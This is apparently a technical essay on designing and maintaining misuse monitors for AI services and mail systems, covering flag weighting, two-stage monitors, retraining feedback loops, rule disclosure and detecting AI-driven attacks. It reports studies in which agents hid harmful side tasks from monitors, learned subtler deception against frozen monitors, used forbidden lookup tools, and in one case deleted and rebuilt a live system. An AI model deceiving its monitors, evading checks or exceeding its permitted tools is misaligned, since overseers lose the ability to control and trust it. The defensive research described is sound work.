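Suppose a content flag fires on 80% of malicious accounts and 1% of harmless ones. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is malicious by 80, and the absence of a flag multiplies them by 20/99, or about a fifth. Adversaries then learn to reword their requests, and the flag fires on only 20% of malicious accounts but still 1% of harmless ones. A flag now multiplies the odds by 20, and the absence of one multiplies them by 80/99, or about 0.81, which hardly changes them.

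The table applies these rates to 100,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Before adversaries adapt | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless accounts flagged | 999 | 999 |
| Chance that a flagged account is malicious | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Chance that an unflagged account is malicious | 0.02% | 0.08% |

Without a flag, the chance that an account is malicious is 0.1%. A flagged account is still about 20 times as likely as average to be malicious, so it deserves a closer look. An unflagged account used to be one-fifth as likely as average to be malicious, but is now about as risky as any other. The absence of a flag on features that are easy to fake is therefore no longer a reason to clear an account.

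A monitor should therefore let suspicious text raise an account's score but give little or no credit for innocent text, as the monotonic classifiers in the previous section do by design. In a scoring system that adds up the logarithms of these multipliers, as many do, the gap between a flagged and an unflagged account falls from 6.0 to 3.2. A retrained monitor would therefore give the flag a little over half its original weight, and nearly all of that weight would come from raising the scores of flagged accounts.

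The flag would become useless only if malicious accounts set it off as rarely as harmless ones, at 1%. But it can also lose value without any change in what adversaries do. If honest users start to set it off 5% of the time, perhaps because they have adopted the same AI writing tools, the multiplier drops from 20 to 4.

### When a monitor does better with less to read

Some experimental evidence supports the worry that persuasive text misleads monitors. Researchers gave AI agents ordinary tasks in three simulated settings: long personal-assistant jobs, machine-learning engineering and short programming problems. In some runs, they added a harmful side task. Language-model monitors then scored each transcript for suspicion, and the researchers measured how well the scores separated the harmful runs from the ordinary ones.

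Some of the monitors read only the agent's actions, some only its chain of thought (which counts as content here), and some both. In a fourth type, one model read everything and picked out the suspicious passages, and a second model judged the case from those passages and a description of the agent's main task.

Monitors that read everything at once did best in only one of eight combinations of monitor and setting. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggest this is because agents often explained the side task so openly that the monitor took it for part of the user's request, even though it could see the user's actual instructions. A model that saw only a few extracted passages was more likely to notice that the side task didn't match those instructions.

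On the programming problems, a monitor using the small model GPT-4.1-mini caught 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage when it extracted evidence before judging it than with the best alternative method, at a 1% false positive rate. The gain rose to 31.5 points when the larger GPT-4.1 did the judging, and the extra cost was modest because the judge had so little to read. The method did worse on the long assistant jobs, where the extracting model often considered the side task harmless and left out the most telling passages. The researchers don't yet recommend it for practical use. Weaker monitors gained more from filtering than stronger ones, so today's models, which are far more capable than those in the experiment, may need it less, but agents now also produce much longer transcripts.

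None of this supports discarding content. Monitors given only the agent's actions ranked last in five of the eight combinations and first in none. Reading the agent's words selectively helped.

More context can also help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, compared two systems for stopping a model from helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The older system used separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's reply, while the newer one used a single classifier that read the reply in the context of the request. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older system and 2 in 226,000 on the newer one. The newer system's rate was less than half the older one's, but chance could explain the gap, because even at the older rate testers would have found only about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts.

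These findings are compatible. A request helps a monitor interpret a reply, and a user's instructions help it check what an agent did, but an agent's account of its own conduct may persuade the monitor to stop checking.

### One score, separate alarms or two stages

To compare ways of combining signals, suppose three checks are available for the same 100,000 accounts. The first is the content flag, as it performs after adversaries have adapted. The second is an account flag, built on features that are costly to fake, which fires on 60% of malicious accounts and 5% of harmless ones. The third is a careful reader, either a person or a large model, that recognises 70% of malicious accounts from their full content and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and the checks are assumed to make their mistakes independently.

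| Design | Malicious caught (of 100) | Harmless flagged | Accounts read in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content flag alone | 20 | 999 | 0 |
| Account flag alone | 60 | 4,995 | 0 |
| Either flag | 68 | 5,944 | 0 |
| Both flags | 12 | 50 | 0 |
| Account flag selects, reader judges | 42 | 25 | 5,055 |
| Either flag selects, reader judges | 48 | 30 | 6,012 |
| Reader judges every account | 70 | 500 | 100,000 |

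Separate alarms catch the most adversaries of any option that doesn't involve reading content, but together they wrongly flag nearly 6,000 people. Requiring both flags wrongly flags almost no one but catches few adversaries, and it has the weakness that MITRE's scoring assigns to conditions joined with AND.

A single score makes better use of partial evidence. An account with slightly odd wording and a slightly odd payment record might trigger neither alarm, but its combined score could still be high enough to act on. However, good credentials can offset bad content. In this example, a clean account record multiplies the odds of misuse by 0.42, so when a stolen account with a clean record sends a flagged request, the odds are less than half what the request alone would suggest. The designer can prevent this by capping the credit for a good record, or by removing it for the most dangerous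 requests.

Ball also argues for showing decision-makers a single score. If they see each feature separately, they will weigh the features as the latest data suggest, which brings back the gaming that committing to a rule was meant to discourage. Showing them only the total prevents this and can make their decisions more accurate. But a reviewer who sees only a total can't explain a ban or notice that the monitor has misclassified a joke, and Ball's model doesn't account for either need. A compromise would be to use fixed weights to choose who gets reviewed, then show the reviewer the evidence.

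A two-stage monitor produces by far the fewest false positives for each adversary caught. When the account flag selects accounts for the reader to judge, the monitor wrongly accuses 25 people, compared with 5,944 for separate alarms, and the reader sees about 5% of the accounts. The first stage can be wrong often because it only passes cases to the reader.

Cunningham and colleagues built a production system along these lines, although both of its stages respond to the content of the conversation. An activation probe checks every exchange with almost no extra computation and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier, which is a small language model. The final score is a weighted average, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the computation that the single classifier had needed.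 Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone, and better than averaging the scores of two classifiers of the same kind. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, while the two similar classifiers tended to make the same ones. This supports pairing content with account records, which have even less in common, but the study did not include such a pair.

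In a two-stage design, the reader never sees what the first stage misses. If only features that are costly to fake select cases, the first offender and the insider are never selected, however damning their requests. In the example, letting the content flag select cases as well raises the number of malicious accounts caught from 42 to 48, but adds about a thousand readings and five false accusations. A provider should also send the reader a small random sample of the accounts that neither flag selected, because otherwise it has no way to find out what the other 32 malicious accounts are doing.

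## How adversaries and monitors change after deployment

The detection rates in the last comparison are fixed, but a real monitor's rates change once adversaries notice it. Strategic classification covers one round of this change: the designer sets a rule and adversaries respond. In practice, the operator then retrains the monitor on the new cases, adversaries respond to the new version, and the cycle repeats. Performative prediction covers whether this cycle settles, and whether it settles on a good monitor.

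Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that appear once a model with parameters θ is in use. For a monitor, θ might be a cut-off, and D(θ) the mix of harmful and harmless accounts under that cut-off, with the features they then display. A model's performative risk is its average loss (a measure of error) on D(θ), the data that result from its own deployment.

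A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data it produces itself.

### When retraining settles

Suppose a provider requires an account to have some days of ordinary use before it can reach a sensitive tool. Each time the provider retrains its monitor, the best requirement for the latest data is 10 days plus s times the previous requirement. The sensitivity s here reflects how much extra history adversaries acquire for each extra day the provider requires.

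| Retraining | Requirement if s = 0.5 | Requirement if s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1st | 10 | 10 |
| 2nd | 15 | 22 |
| 3rd | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 10th | 20.0 | 260 |

If the sensitivity is 0.5, each change is half the size of the one before, and the account-age requirement settles at 20 days. If it is 1.2, perhaps because adversaries buy accounts older than they need, each change is 20% larger than the one before, and the requirement never settles. The provider would have shut out most of its new customers long before the requirement reached 260 days.

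Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε is the sensitivity, or how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values. When it is high, the data leave little doubt about which model is best.
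- β is the smoothness constant of the loss, or how much its slope can change when the data move by one unit. When it is high, a small shift in the data can move the best model a long way.

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below 1. In the table, γ and β both equal 1 if the loss is half the squared distance between the requirement and a target computed from the data, so the condition becomes that s is below 1.

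Sensitivity is high when features are easy to fake. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose 18,357 applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Moving a feature by d cost an applicant d²/2ε, so the sensitivity was exactly one divided by the manipulation cost as the Kenya study defined it. Retraining settled within a few rounds when sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high. The Kenya study estimated that one more cent of reward per text would change the number of texts by about 33, while one more cent per call received would change the number of calls by only 0.9.

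The condition guarantees convergence, but some cases that don't meet it also converge. Perdomo and colleagues adjusted their simulated model in small steps instead of refitting it each time. It converged at low sensitivities, even though none of the sensitivities they tried met the condition for that method.

A designer can also make retraining steadier by penalising large parameters, which raises γ. With a penalty of a quarter of the squared requirement, the sequence with s = 1.2 settles at about 33 days. But the best requirement for the resulting data would be 50 days, so the provider gets a stable rule that is too lenient.

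Adversaries who change all at once can also prevent retraining from settling on a stable model. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the model predicts less than ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0, and each is as wrong as possible. Always predicting ½ is optimal, with a squared error of ¼ instead of 1, but no stable model exists. A monitor could cycle in the same way if adversaries switched together between virtual cards and stolen keys, depending on which it checked less. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also warns that retraining can quickly become unstable when a small change in the model causes an abrupt change in the data. Buying an old account is an abrupt change of this kind.

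### A stable monitor that is not the best one

Suppose a provider can give suspicious wording full or half weight, and adversaries disguise their wording thoroughly only if it has full weight. The error rates below are invented.

| Weight on wording | Error on data produced under full weight | Error on data produced under half weight |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10% | 4% |
| Half | 12% | 6% |

Half weight is optimal because its error is 6% once adversaries have adapted to it, compared with 10% for full weight. But it isn't stable, because a team that retrains on data collected under half weight finds that full weight would cut the error to 4%, and switches. Adversaries then disguise their wording, and the error rises to 10%. The team won't return to half weight when it retrains again, because half weight's error on the new data is 12%. In Frankel and Kartik's example in the previous section,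 the stable weight (0.68) is also higher than the optimal one (0.59).

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model, meaning one that retraining on the data it produces would leave unchanged, is at most 2Lε/γ from an optimal one. Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes, L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature in the model's parameters. When features are costly to fake, ε is small, so a team that keeps retraining will end up close to the best monitor. When features are easy to fake, the team may have to set the weights lower than the latest data favour.

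Knowing where to hold them is difficult. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a team can confirm that a model is stable from the data it produces, but confirming that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each on the data that model would produce. A provider can realistically try only a few alternatives, and each must run long enough for adversaries to react.

### Missing labels, delay and departure

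The theory assumes that the operator learns the truth about every case after each round. But when a monitor blocks an account, the operator usually never finds out what its owner would have done. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that this can badly mislead retraining even when nobody changes their behaviour. In their example, every loan applicant would repay, but the model rejects nine in ten because of a feature that has no bearing on repayment. With complete data, the best weight on that feature is zero and the lender accepts everybody. But the lender sees outcomes only for the accepted tenth, all of whom repay, so retraining pushes the weight to the highest value allowed. Retraining could similarly reinforce a monitor's rule of blocking everyone who signs in through a proxy, even if proxy use has no bearing on misuse.

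Their remedy is to put a range on what the missing labels could be and train against nearly the worst case within it. For example, a provider might know from reviews that between 10% and 40% of blocked proxy users are harmful. The possible error in each retraining grows with the share of cases blocked times the width of the range. If the provider blocks 5% of accounts, that product is 0.015, compared with 0.05 if it knows nothing about them. In lending experiments, the method closely matched retraining with every label. Monitors are a harder case because a lender learns whether accepted applicants repay, while a provider may never learn that an accepted account caused harm.

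Adversaries also take time to learn. In the basic theory, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the data depend only on the current model. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) instead assumes that people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule has a fraction m of the weight of the next newer one. In some worst cases, the decision-maker's mistakes grow in proportion to 1/(1 − m), which is a factor of ten when m is 0.9. People who prepare for an outdated rule are harder to anticipate than people who know the current one. Delay also makes a new monitor look better than it is, because for the first few weeks adversaries are still disguising themselves from the old one.

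Some adversaries leave instead of adapting, which is a success for the provider but can spoil its training data. If a check on virtual cards drives fraudsters to a competitor, recent data will contain few harmful accounts with virtual cards. A monitor retrained on those data will give virtual cards less weight, and the fraudsters can come back.

Monitoring can also drive away honest users. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) reviews feedback loops in which a model's own decisions cause a group to shrink in the training data, and the group can vanish from it. Suppose 100 honest and 10 harmful accounts use a proxy, so 9% of proxy users are harmful. If repeated identity checks drive away 80 of the honest ones, the share rises to 33%. Proxy use now looks like much stronger evidence of misuse, although no adversary has changed behavior.

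### Whether to publish the rule

Keeping the rule secret seems likely to slow adversaries down. *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) measures the effect of publishing a rule as the designer's loss with a public rule divided by the loss with a hidden one. In the Kenyan experiment, disclosure worsened the performance of ordinary rules much more than that of rules trained to allow for manipulation costs. Publishing a rule is therefore less risky when it relies mainly on features that are costly to fake.

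Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that secrecy can also reduce accuracy when the designer expects people to adjust to the rule. They call the resulting increase in error the price of opacity. Suppose that, on the earlier trust scale, honest users score between 50 and 100, can raise their scores by up to 20 points, and face a cut-off of 70. If they know the cut-off, all of them reach it. If they believe it is 68, those who start below 68 stop there, and those who start between 68 and 70 stay put because they think they already pass. The monitor then rejects everyone who started below 70, which is 40% of honest users if their scores are spread evenly. A two-point mistake has this large an effect because people who adjust their scores tend to stop right at the cut-off they believe in.

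Hiding a monitor's rule can also make the monitor more accurate (a negative "price of opacity"), because adversaries misjudge a hidden rule too. Most honest users of an AI service never adjust to its monitor, which weakens the case for openness. But Ghalme and colleagues found in experiments with loan data that secrecy can disproportionately harm people with few social connections, because they have fewer people to learn the rule from. A student whose account is blocked may likewise know nobody else in that position, whereas sellers of fraudulent accounts can pool what they discover.

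A monitor faces both pure adversaries and people whose interests partly match its designer's. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) finds that a designer who randomises decisions gains by hiding the random choices from the first group, but gains by revealing them to the second.

Disclosure can also be partial. The law article *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) argues that institutions often overstate the risk of gaming, sometimes to hide poor decisions, and that different audiences should receive different information. For instance, an institution can publish its error rates without helping anyone game the rule. For a monitor, this suggests publishing the false positive rate and the steps an honest user can take to qualify, such as verifying their identity. The provider can show exact cut-offs and lists of linked accounts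 only to an auditor.

Publishing a decoy rule instead would mislead customers who follow it in good faith, and the decoy would stop working once adversaries compared it with actual decisions. A provider might still be tempted to publish one. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* that an institution can lower its own risk by showing people one model and using another. They also find that an institution's concern for its reputation is not enough to protect users.

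### Training a model against its monitor

An adversary who adapts to a deployed monitor must spend resources on each attempt and usually learns little from it. Developers can create a different kind of pressure by making a monitor's score part of an AI model's training, so that the model loses reward whenever the monitor flags a response as deceptive. During training, the model generates many thousands of responses, each one is scored, and those that earn high reward become more likely. If the monitor misses some kind of deception, training can reinforce it even if no one intends to deceive.

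Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested whether updating the monitor during training prevents this. The "partial observability" in the title means that whoever rewards an agent mostly judges its results, without checking how it got them. They used three tasks:

- In role-play, the agent is a professional whose private work log records a mistake or misdeed. A client asks what went wrong, and the agent can own up or mislead.
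- In search, the agent answers factual questions using web results. It also has access to a lookup tool that returns the correct answer, which the instructions forbid it to use.
- In shopping, the agent buys a product that fits a request from a catalogue of about 1.18 million, with two forbidden tools that would make this easier.

When Li and colleagues trained agents only for task success, the agents used the forbidden lookup in almost every search. The researchers then added a monitor that read the full record of what the agent did. They froze the monitor in one version and kept training it alongside the agent in the other.

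| Agent | Monitor | Deceptive answers in role-play | Searches using the forbidden lookup | Purchases completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Frozen | 60.4% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Updated | 6.3% | 0.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Frozen | 22.4% | 97.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Updated | 9.4% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Frozen | 96.6% | 24.8% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Updated | 7.2% | 0.0% | 85.9% |

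Agents trained against frozen monitors eventually found subtler forms of deception that the monitors missed. The worst result was for Qwen3-8B in role-play, which deceived in 69.0% of cases before training, 30.9% after training with no monitor, and 96.6% after training against a frozen monitor. Frozen monitors did reduce deception in role-play for the two smaller agents. The margins of error there are as wide as 37 percentage points, but the search results are far more precise and point the same way.

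Updating worked partly because the monitor's accusations had to match a record. The monitor had to quote both the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it. A separate verifier model, which stayed fixed throughout, then checked each accusation. It used simple text matching to confirm that the quotations were genuine, then judged whether they supported the accusation. The monitor earned reward for sound accusations and lost it for unfounded ones, while the agent lost reward only for deception that the verifier confirmed. When Li and colleagues removed the text matching, the verifier approved about half of the false claims, and the agent used the forbidden lookup in 99.9% of searches. Removing the verifier's step-by-step reasoning was just as damaging.

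Li and colleagues prove that the agent and the monitor are both honest at equilibrium under two conditions. The penalty for deception must exceed what the agent gains by it, and the verifier's error must stay below half the reward for a correct accusation. The measured error was about 18% of that reward with Qwen3-8B as verifier and 48.5% with Gemma, just under the 50% limit.

The monitor didn't have to be as capable as the agent. A 3-billion-parameter monitor kept the 8-billion-parameter agent's deception in role-play to 5.6%, though it usually needed more updates. But all of these models are small, and using a forbidden tool leaves an unmistakable entry in the log. The monitor could also be updated several times for each change to the agent, whereas an operator facing criminals can't control how fast they adapt. Developers should evaluate the finished model with a different monitor from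 the one used in training, because the model has already learned to score well on that one.

### Keeping a monitor working

For every case, flagged or not, the operator should log the features as they stood at the time, the score, the version of the monitor and the action taken. If the correct label becomes known later, the operator should add it to the log with its date and source. Reviewers need a random sample of blocked cases as well as the one of unflagged cases, to find out whom the monitor wrongly stops. Fybish and Susnjak's review covers a related precaution, a hold-out group to which the model's decisions don't apply. A hold-out group is reasonable for spam but too dangerous for requests about biological weapons, where operators have to rely on reviewing blocked cases.

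The operator also needs to know whether its own decisions are changing the outcomes it records. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a test for this and suggests repeating it at set intervals, with a fixed number of cases each time. A provider could, for example, take 2,000 borderline accounts out of every 100,000, require an identity check from a random half of them, and compare later misuse in the two halves.

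Retraining a monitor only on a fixed schedule risks reacting to random variation in its measured performance. If a monitor catches 60% of 25 known harmful cases, its true detection rate could easily be 40% or 80%. With 400 cases, the margin is about 5 points either way. A sensible trigger for retraining is a fall in detection, or a rise in false positives, that is too large to be chance. The operator should judge the new version only after adversaries have had time to react to it, and should keep old harmful cases in the training data in case the people behind them return. The operator should also retest a monitor for AI agents with every model release, because a model's control over its own chain of thought can change.

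The logs can also help distinguish between problems that look alike:

| What the logs and reviews find | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases continue but no longer show the feature | Adversaries have adapted | Lower its weight and look for a replacement |
| Harmful cases become rarer even in random samples | Adversaries have left | Keep the feature |
| More harmless accounts show the feature | Honest habits have changed | Retrain |
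| Each retraining moves the cut-off further than the last | Sensitivity is too high | Fix the cut-off and look for a replacement |

The operator can estimate the last of these from its history by dividing each change in the cut-off by the previous change. In the account-age example, changes of 10, 5 and 2.5 days give a ratio of 0.5, so the cut-off is settling. Changes of 10, 12 and 14.4 days give a ratio of 1.2, so further retraining will make things worse.

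A feature also needs replacing when the cheapest way to fake it costs less than an attacker gains by passing the monitor, even if the detection rate hasn't fallen yet. Checking the market price of old accounts and stolen logins every few months can give some warning. The old feature can usually stay in the monitor at a low weight.

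## Detecting AI-written attacks and accounts that misuse AI

Mail services and AI providers both need features that AI hasn't made cheaper to fake, but they have different records to draw on.

### A phishing email that AI helped to disguise

On 18 August 2025, Microsoft detected and blocked a phishing campaign aimed mainly at organisations in the United States. The attackers sent a fake file-sharing notice from a small business's email account that they had taken over. The attachment was named to look like a PDF but was an SVG, an image format that can contain scripts. Opening it led to a web page with a CAPTCHA. Microsoft saw only this page because its software had blocked the campaign, but it considers it very likely that a fake sign-in page came next.

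Attackers usually hide such code with encryption, but here they appear to have used AI to disguise the code in the file as a business dashboard with invisible chart bars. They encoded the real instructions as a long string of words such as "revenue" and "shares". Microsoft's AI tool, Security Copilot, classified the code as probably written by a language model and listed its long descriptive names, over-engineered structure and generic comments as evidence. Microsoft offers no independent evidence of how the attackers wrote it.

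Microsoft says its filters rely mostly on an attack's infrastructure, its behaviour and how its messages arrive, and that these are "largely unaffected" by whether a person or a model wrote the code. That is plausible, since using a model to write a script doesn't change the address that sends it. Five signals contributed to the block, but a designer also needs to know how hard each would be for attackers to change once they had a reason to.

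| Signal | What the attackers would have to do to change it |
|---|---|
| Email addressed to its own sender, with the real targets hidden | Address each message normally |
| SVG file named like a PDF | Use another file type or a plain link |
| Redirect to a domain already linked to phishing | Buy a new domain for a few dollars |
| Code that hides its purpose | Expose the redirect to scanners, or do without the script |
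| Page that tracks sessions and identifies browsers | Give up a way of showing different visitors different pages |

The attackers could fix the addressing and the file name in minutes, and both belong near the bottom of MITRE's scale. The domain was a useful signal because these attackers had reused one with a record. In a later account of phishing campaigns, Microsoft describes attackers who use disposable infrastructure and several redirects. Even in the August case, Microsoft's published indicators list the phishing address as first and last seen on the same day, so a rule that looked only for that address would have been out of date almost at once.

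Attackers would find it harder to give up hidden code and browser identification, because these help hide the page from scanners. But many legitimate websites also track their visitors and compress their code until it is hard to read, so a monitor that used these signals alone would raise many false alarms. None of the five signals is both hard to change and specific to phishing. Together they were enough to stop this campaign, but one success doesn't show how many similar campaigns got through.

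Microsoft also suggests that traits of AI-written code, such as verbose names and redundant logic, can become new signals. These are content features, which an attacker can change by asking the model for a different style. They also become weaker evidence of malicious intent as more honest programmers use the same models.

### Steps the attacker still has to take

An attacker who wants a password has to get the victim to type it somewhere the attacker can read it. This requirement looks like a conserved feature. A mail service can follow a link and check whether the page imitates a well-known company's sign-in page on an unrelated domain. It can repeat the check when the recipient clicks, in case the page was harmless when the message arrived.

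Some attackers no longer need a fake sign-in page. Microsoft describes a case in which a document-sharing lure persuaded someone to start a real Microsoft sign-in by device code, a method meant for devices without a convenient keyboard. The device displays a code, and whoever enters it on Microsoft's site gives the device access to their account. The victim therefore let the attacker in without revealing a password. Microsoft's software detected the unusual sign-in and the activity that followed, linked them to the email, and cut off the attacker within four minutes, before any payroll fraud. Microsoft says it now automatically contains more than 81,000 hijacked accounts a month this way, but doesn't say how many accounts it cuts off by mistake.

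The password page was therefore one of several ways to reach the attacker's goal. Whatever the method, the attacker has to gain access to someone else's account and then profit from it, so a designer should look for features of those two steps.

The way an attacker collects money can be the hardest part of an attack to replace. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) followed spam advertisements through to the sale. The researchers collected three months of spam, traced the domains and servers behind it, and made more than 100 purchases from the advertised sites. Spammers had plenty of domains and hosting companies to choose from, but a handful of banks handled the card payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software on offer. A spammer can register a new domain in minutes, but a seller who loses a bank has to persuade another one to take the business. That can take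 weeks, and rewording the emails doesn't avoid it.

Merchant accounts constrained spammers because people selling through spam needed to receive card payments, and banks examine the merchants they accept. Someone misusing an AI service only needs to make payments, which any working card allows, so an AI provider can't expect payment records to constrain its adversaries as tightly. Criminals who collect ransoms in cryptocurrency don't need a merchant account either.

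Another idea was to limit spam by making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be in two ways, one based on spammers' profits and the other on the assumption that spammers would steal computing time from insecure machines. Both gave similar levels of difficulty. Using records from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles this hard would prevent a significant number of honest senders from sending their usual volume of email.

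Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work Can Work*, proposed giving harder puzzles to senders with poor reputations, so that spam would again take more work to send than honest email. This defense relies heavily on reputation, which attackers can also steal. The attackers in Microsoft's case sent their messages from a real business's account, so they benefited from whatever good reputation it had.

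### What a signature proves

A mail service can let honest senders prove where their messages come from, instead of trying to recognise forgeries. Under a standard called DomainKeys Identified Mail, the sender's mail server signs each message with a secret key and publishes a matching public key under its domain name. The recipient's mail service uses the public key to check that a server with the secret key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since. C2PA, a standard developed by technology and media companies, does something similar for pictures, sound and video, with a camera or editing program attaching a signed record of the file's origin and edits.

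Once the system is running, signing takes an honest sender almost no effort. A forger without the key can't realistically produce a valid signature, so a signature is close to an index. But it only proves control of the key. An attacker who registers a domain resembling a bank's can validly sign messages from that domain, and email sent through a hijacked business account will normally carry the business's real signature. A valid signature therefore shouldn't clear a message that has other signs of phishing.

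A missing signature is stronger evidence of forgery when more honest senders sign. Suppose that 2% of genuine photographs carry a signed record and no fake ones do. A missing record then multiplies the odds that a photograph is fake by only 1/0.98, or about 1.02. A genuine photograph may lack a record because the camera was old or because a website removed the record during upload. Now suppose that a bank signs 99.9% of its email and that no forger can produce its signature. If a message in the bank's name is unsigned, the odds that it is forged are multiplied by 1,000.

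The owner of an email domain can use a standard called DMARC to ask mail services to reject or set aside messages that use the domain's name but fail authentication. Nothing equivalent exists for photographs in general, so a news site can use signed records to confirm genuine pictures but can't treat unsigned ones as suspect. A missing record also doesn't show that AI made a picture. A signed label saying that AI made a picture is informative when present, but anyone who wants to deceive has a reason to remove it.

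### Personas that never waver

An influence campaign may never ask its readers to click on anything or send money, so a monitor has no password page or bank to look for. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, proposed a different signal, that AI personas may be too consistent. Olejnik gave eight invented political personas to four language models small enough to run on personal computers. Each persona had an ideology, a style and a tone, such as "far right, aggressive, sarcastic". The models replied to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, producing 11,520 replies, and none refused.

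Another language model scored how well each reply matched its persona, and the median was between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. Ideology also varied little from topic to topic. For the median persona, the standard deviation of the ideology score was about 6% of its average. The personas became more extreme when they had to answer a counter-argument. The share of strongly ideological replies from far-left and far-right personas rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%. Olejnik concludes that defenders should look at whole conversations, since a single post reveals less.

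Olejnik didn't score any human posts for comparison or test a detector. Committed partisans may be just as consistent as the personas, in which case a consistency check would flag them too. Even a fairly good detector can flag mostly human accounts when automated accounts are rare. If 1% of a forum's accounts are automated, and a consistency check flags 80% of them and 5% of human accounts, 86% of the accounts it flags belong to people.

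An operator could probably also make accounts less consistent by rewriting the few lines that describe each persona. With the same four models, one persona's ideology score varied more than six times as much as another's, so those lines seem to matter more than the model. Olejnik also recommends looking for coordination between accounts and acting against the account farms, scheduling tools and proxies behind them. A campaign needs many accounts to repeat its message, so it would find coordination and this infrastructure harder to give up.

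### Looking for autonomous AI by its behaviour

Behaviour might also reveal an AI system that is acting without human direction. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed indicators such as file hashes and network addresses are poorly suited to detecting such systems, particularly when an agent already has permission to use the tools it misuses. They propose judging an action by its context. For example, copying a database to the usual server during working hours is routine, but copying it to an outside server at three in the morning should trigger an alert.

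They write this as p(v | π, θ), the probability of behaviour v given an observable context π and hidden properties θ, such as the system's goals. In a laboratory, a researcher can hold θ fixed, vary π and record how v changes. A defender of a live system can't control either, and has to infer something about θ from behaviour that is unusual for its context.

Bollinger and colleagues divided behaviour into timing, decisions and outputs, and asked three experts how reliable each would be. All three doubted timing, because an agent can mimic human working hours or may happen to work at a human pace. They thought single decisions by AI-directed and human-directed attackers look much alike, though an entire attack might differ. For example, human criminals often buy stolen passwords from one another, while an agent could carry out every step itself and leave no trace on criminal markets.

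The experts rated outputs highest. One expected an autonomous system to be over-thorough, so that it might disguise a whole program where a person might disguise only one function. Two experts also suggested looking for a mismatch between skill and purpose, such as an attack of the quality expected from a state but aimed at something trivial.

These ratings reflect how experts expect autonomous AI to behave, not how hard that behaviour would be to change. It isn't obviously hard for an agent to do less work than it could, and a human operator could tell it to stop sooner. Over-thoroughness is also common in non-hostile agents. Bollinger and colleagues cite a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business that was supposed to fix a routine bug but instead deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. A company would want to detect that too, but it couldn't tell from the alert whether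 the cause was an adversary or an accident.

They published the framework in June 2026 without testing it on real cases. They also found that security teams don't usually record whether an attack involved AI, so the data for a test would be hard to assemble. Some of their other interviewees thought that human-written signatures for known threats had worked better than general searches for anomalies.

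An agent that relies on a hosted model has to keep contacting the company that runs it, and Bollinger and colleagues consider this network traffic the most reliable structural point of detection now available. The agent can avoid creating this traffic by running an open model on local hardware, but it is then limited to the models and computing power available there. Ordinary software also contacts AI providers all day, so the traffic is most informative on a machine that has no reason to use AI.

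A less ambitious approach is to look for a particular sequence of actions. In *Adversary Brains*, Evron (2026) recalls that in 2013 the security company Mandiant published more than 3,000 indicators for identifying a hacking group called APT1. The group abandoned most of the infrastructure they exposed within about three months. It also hid commands in the comments of web pages, a habit that should have been harder to change because its malware had to read them.

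Evron proposes storing such patterns as hypotheses that software tests continuously against incoming data. Each piece of a pattern gets a weight equal to the negative logarithm of how often it occurs in the defender's normal traffic, so rare pieces count for more. One of Evron's examples is a reset of an account's second login factor, followed by a new identity provider and then a looser access policy. If each step affected 1 account in 100 each week and the steps were independent, all three would coincide on one account in a million. The steps aren't independent, though, because a company that changes its login system may legitimately take all three. Evron hasn't measured the design's detection rate or false positive rate on real traffic.

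### Accounts that copy a model

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they also accuse competitors of distilling those models without permission. A provider trying to detect this can learn little from single requests, because the distiller may be asking ordinary programming questions.

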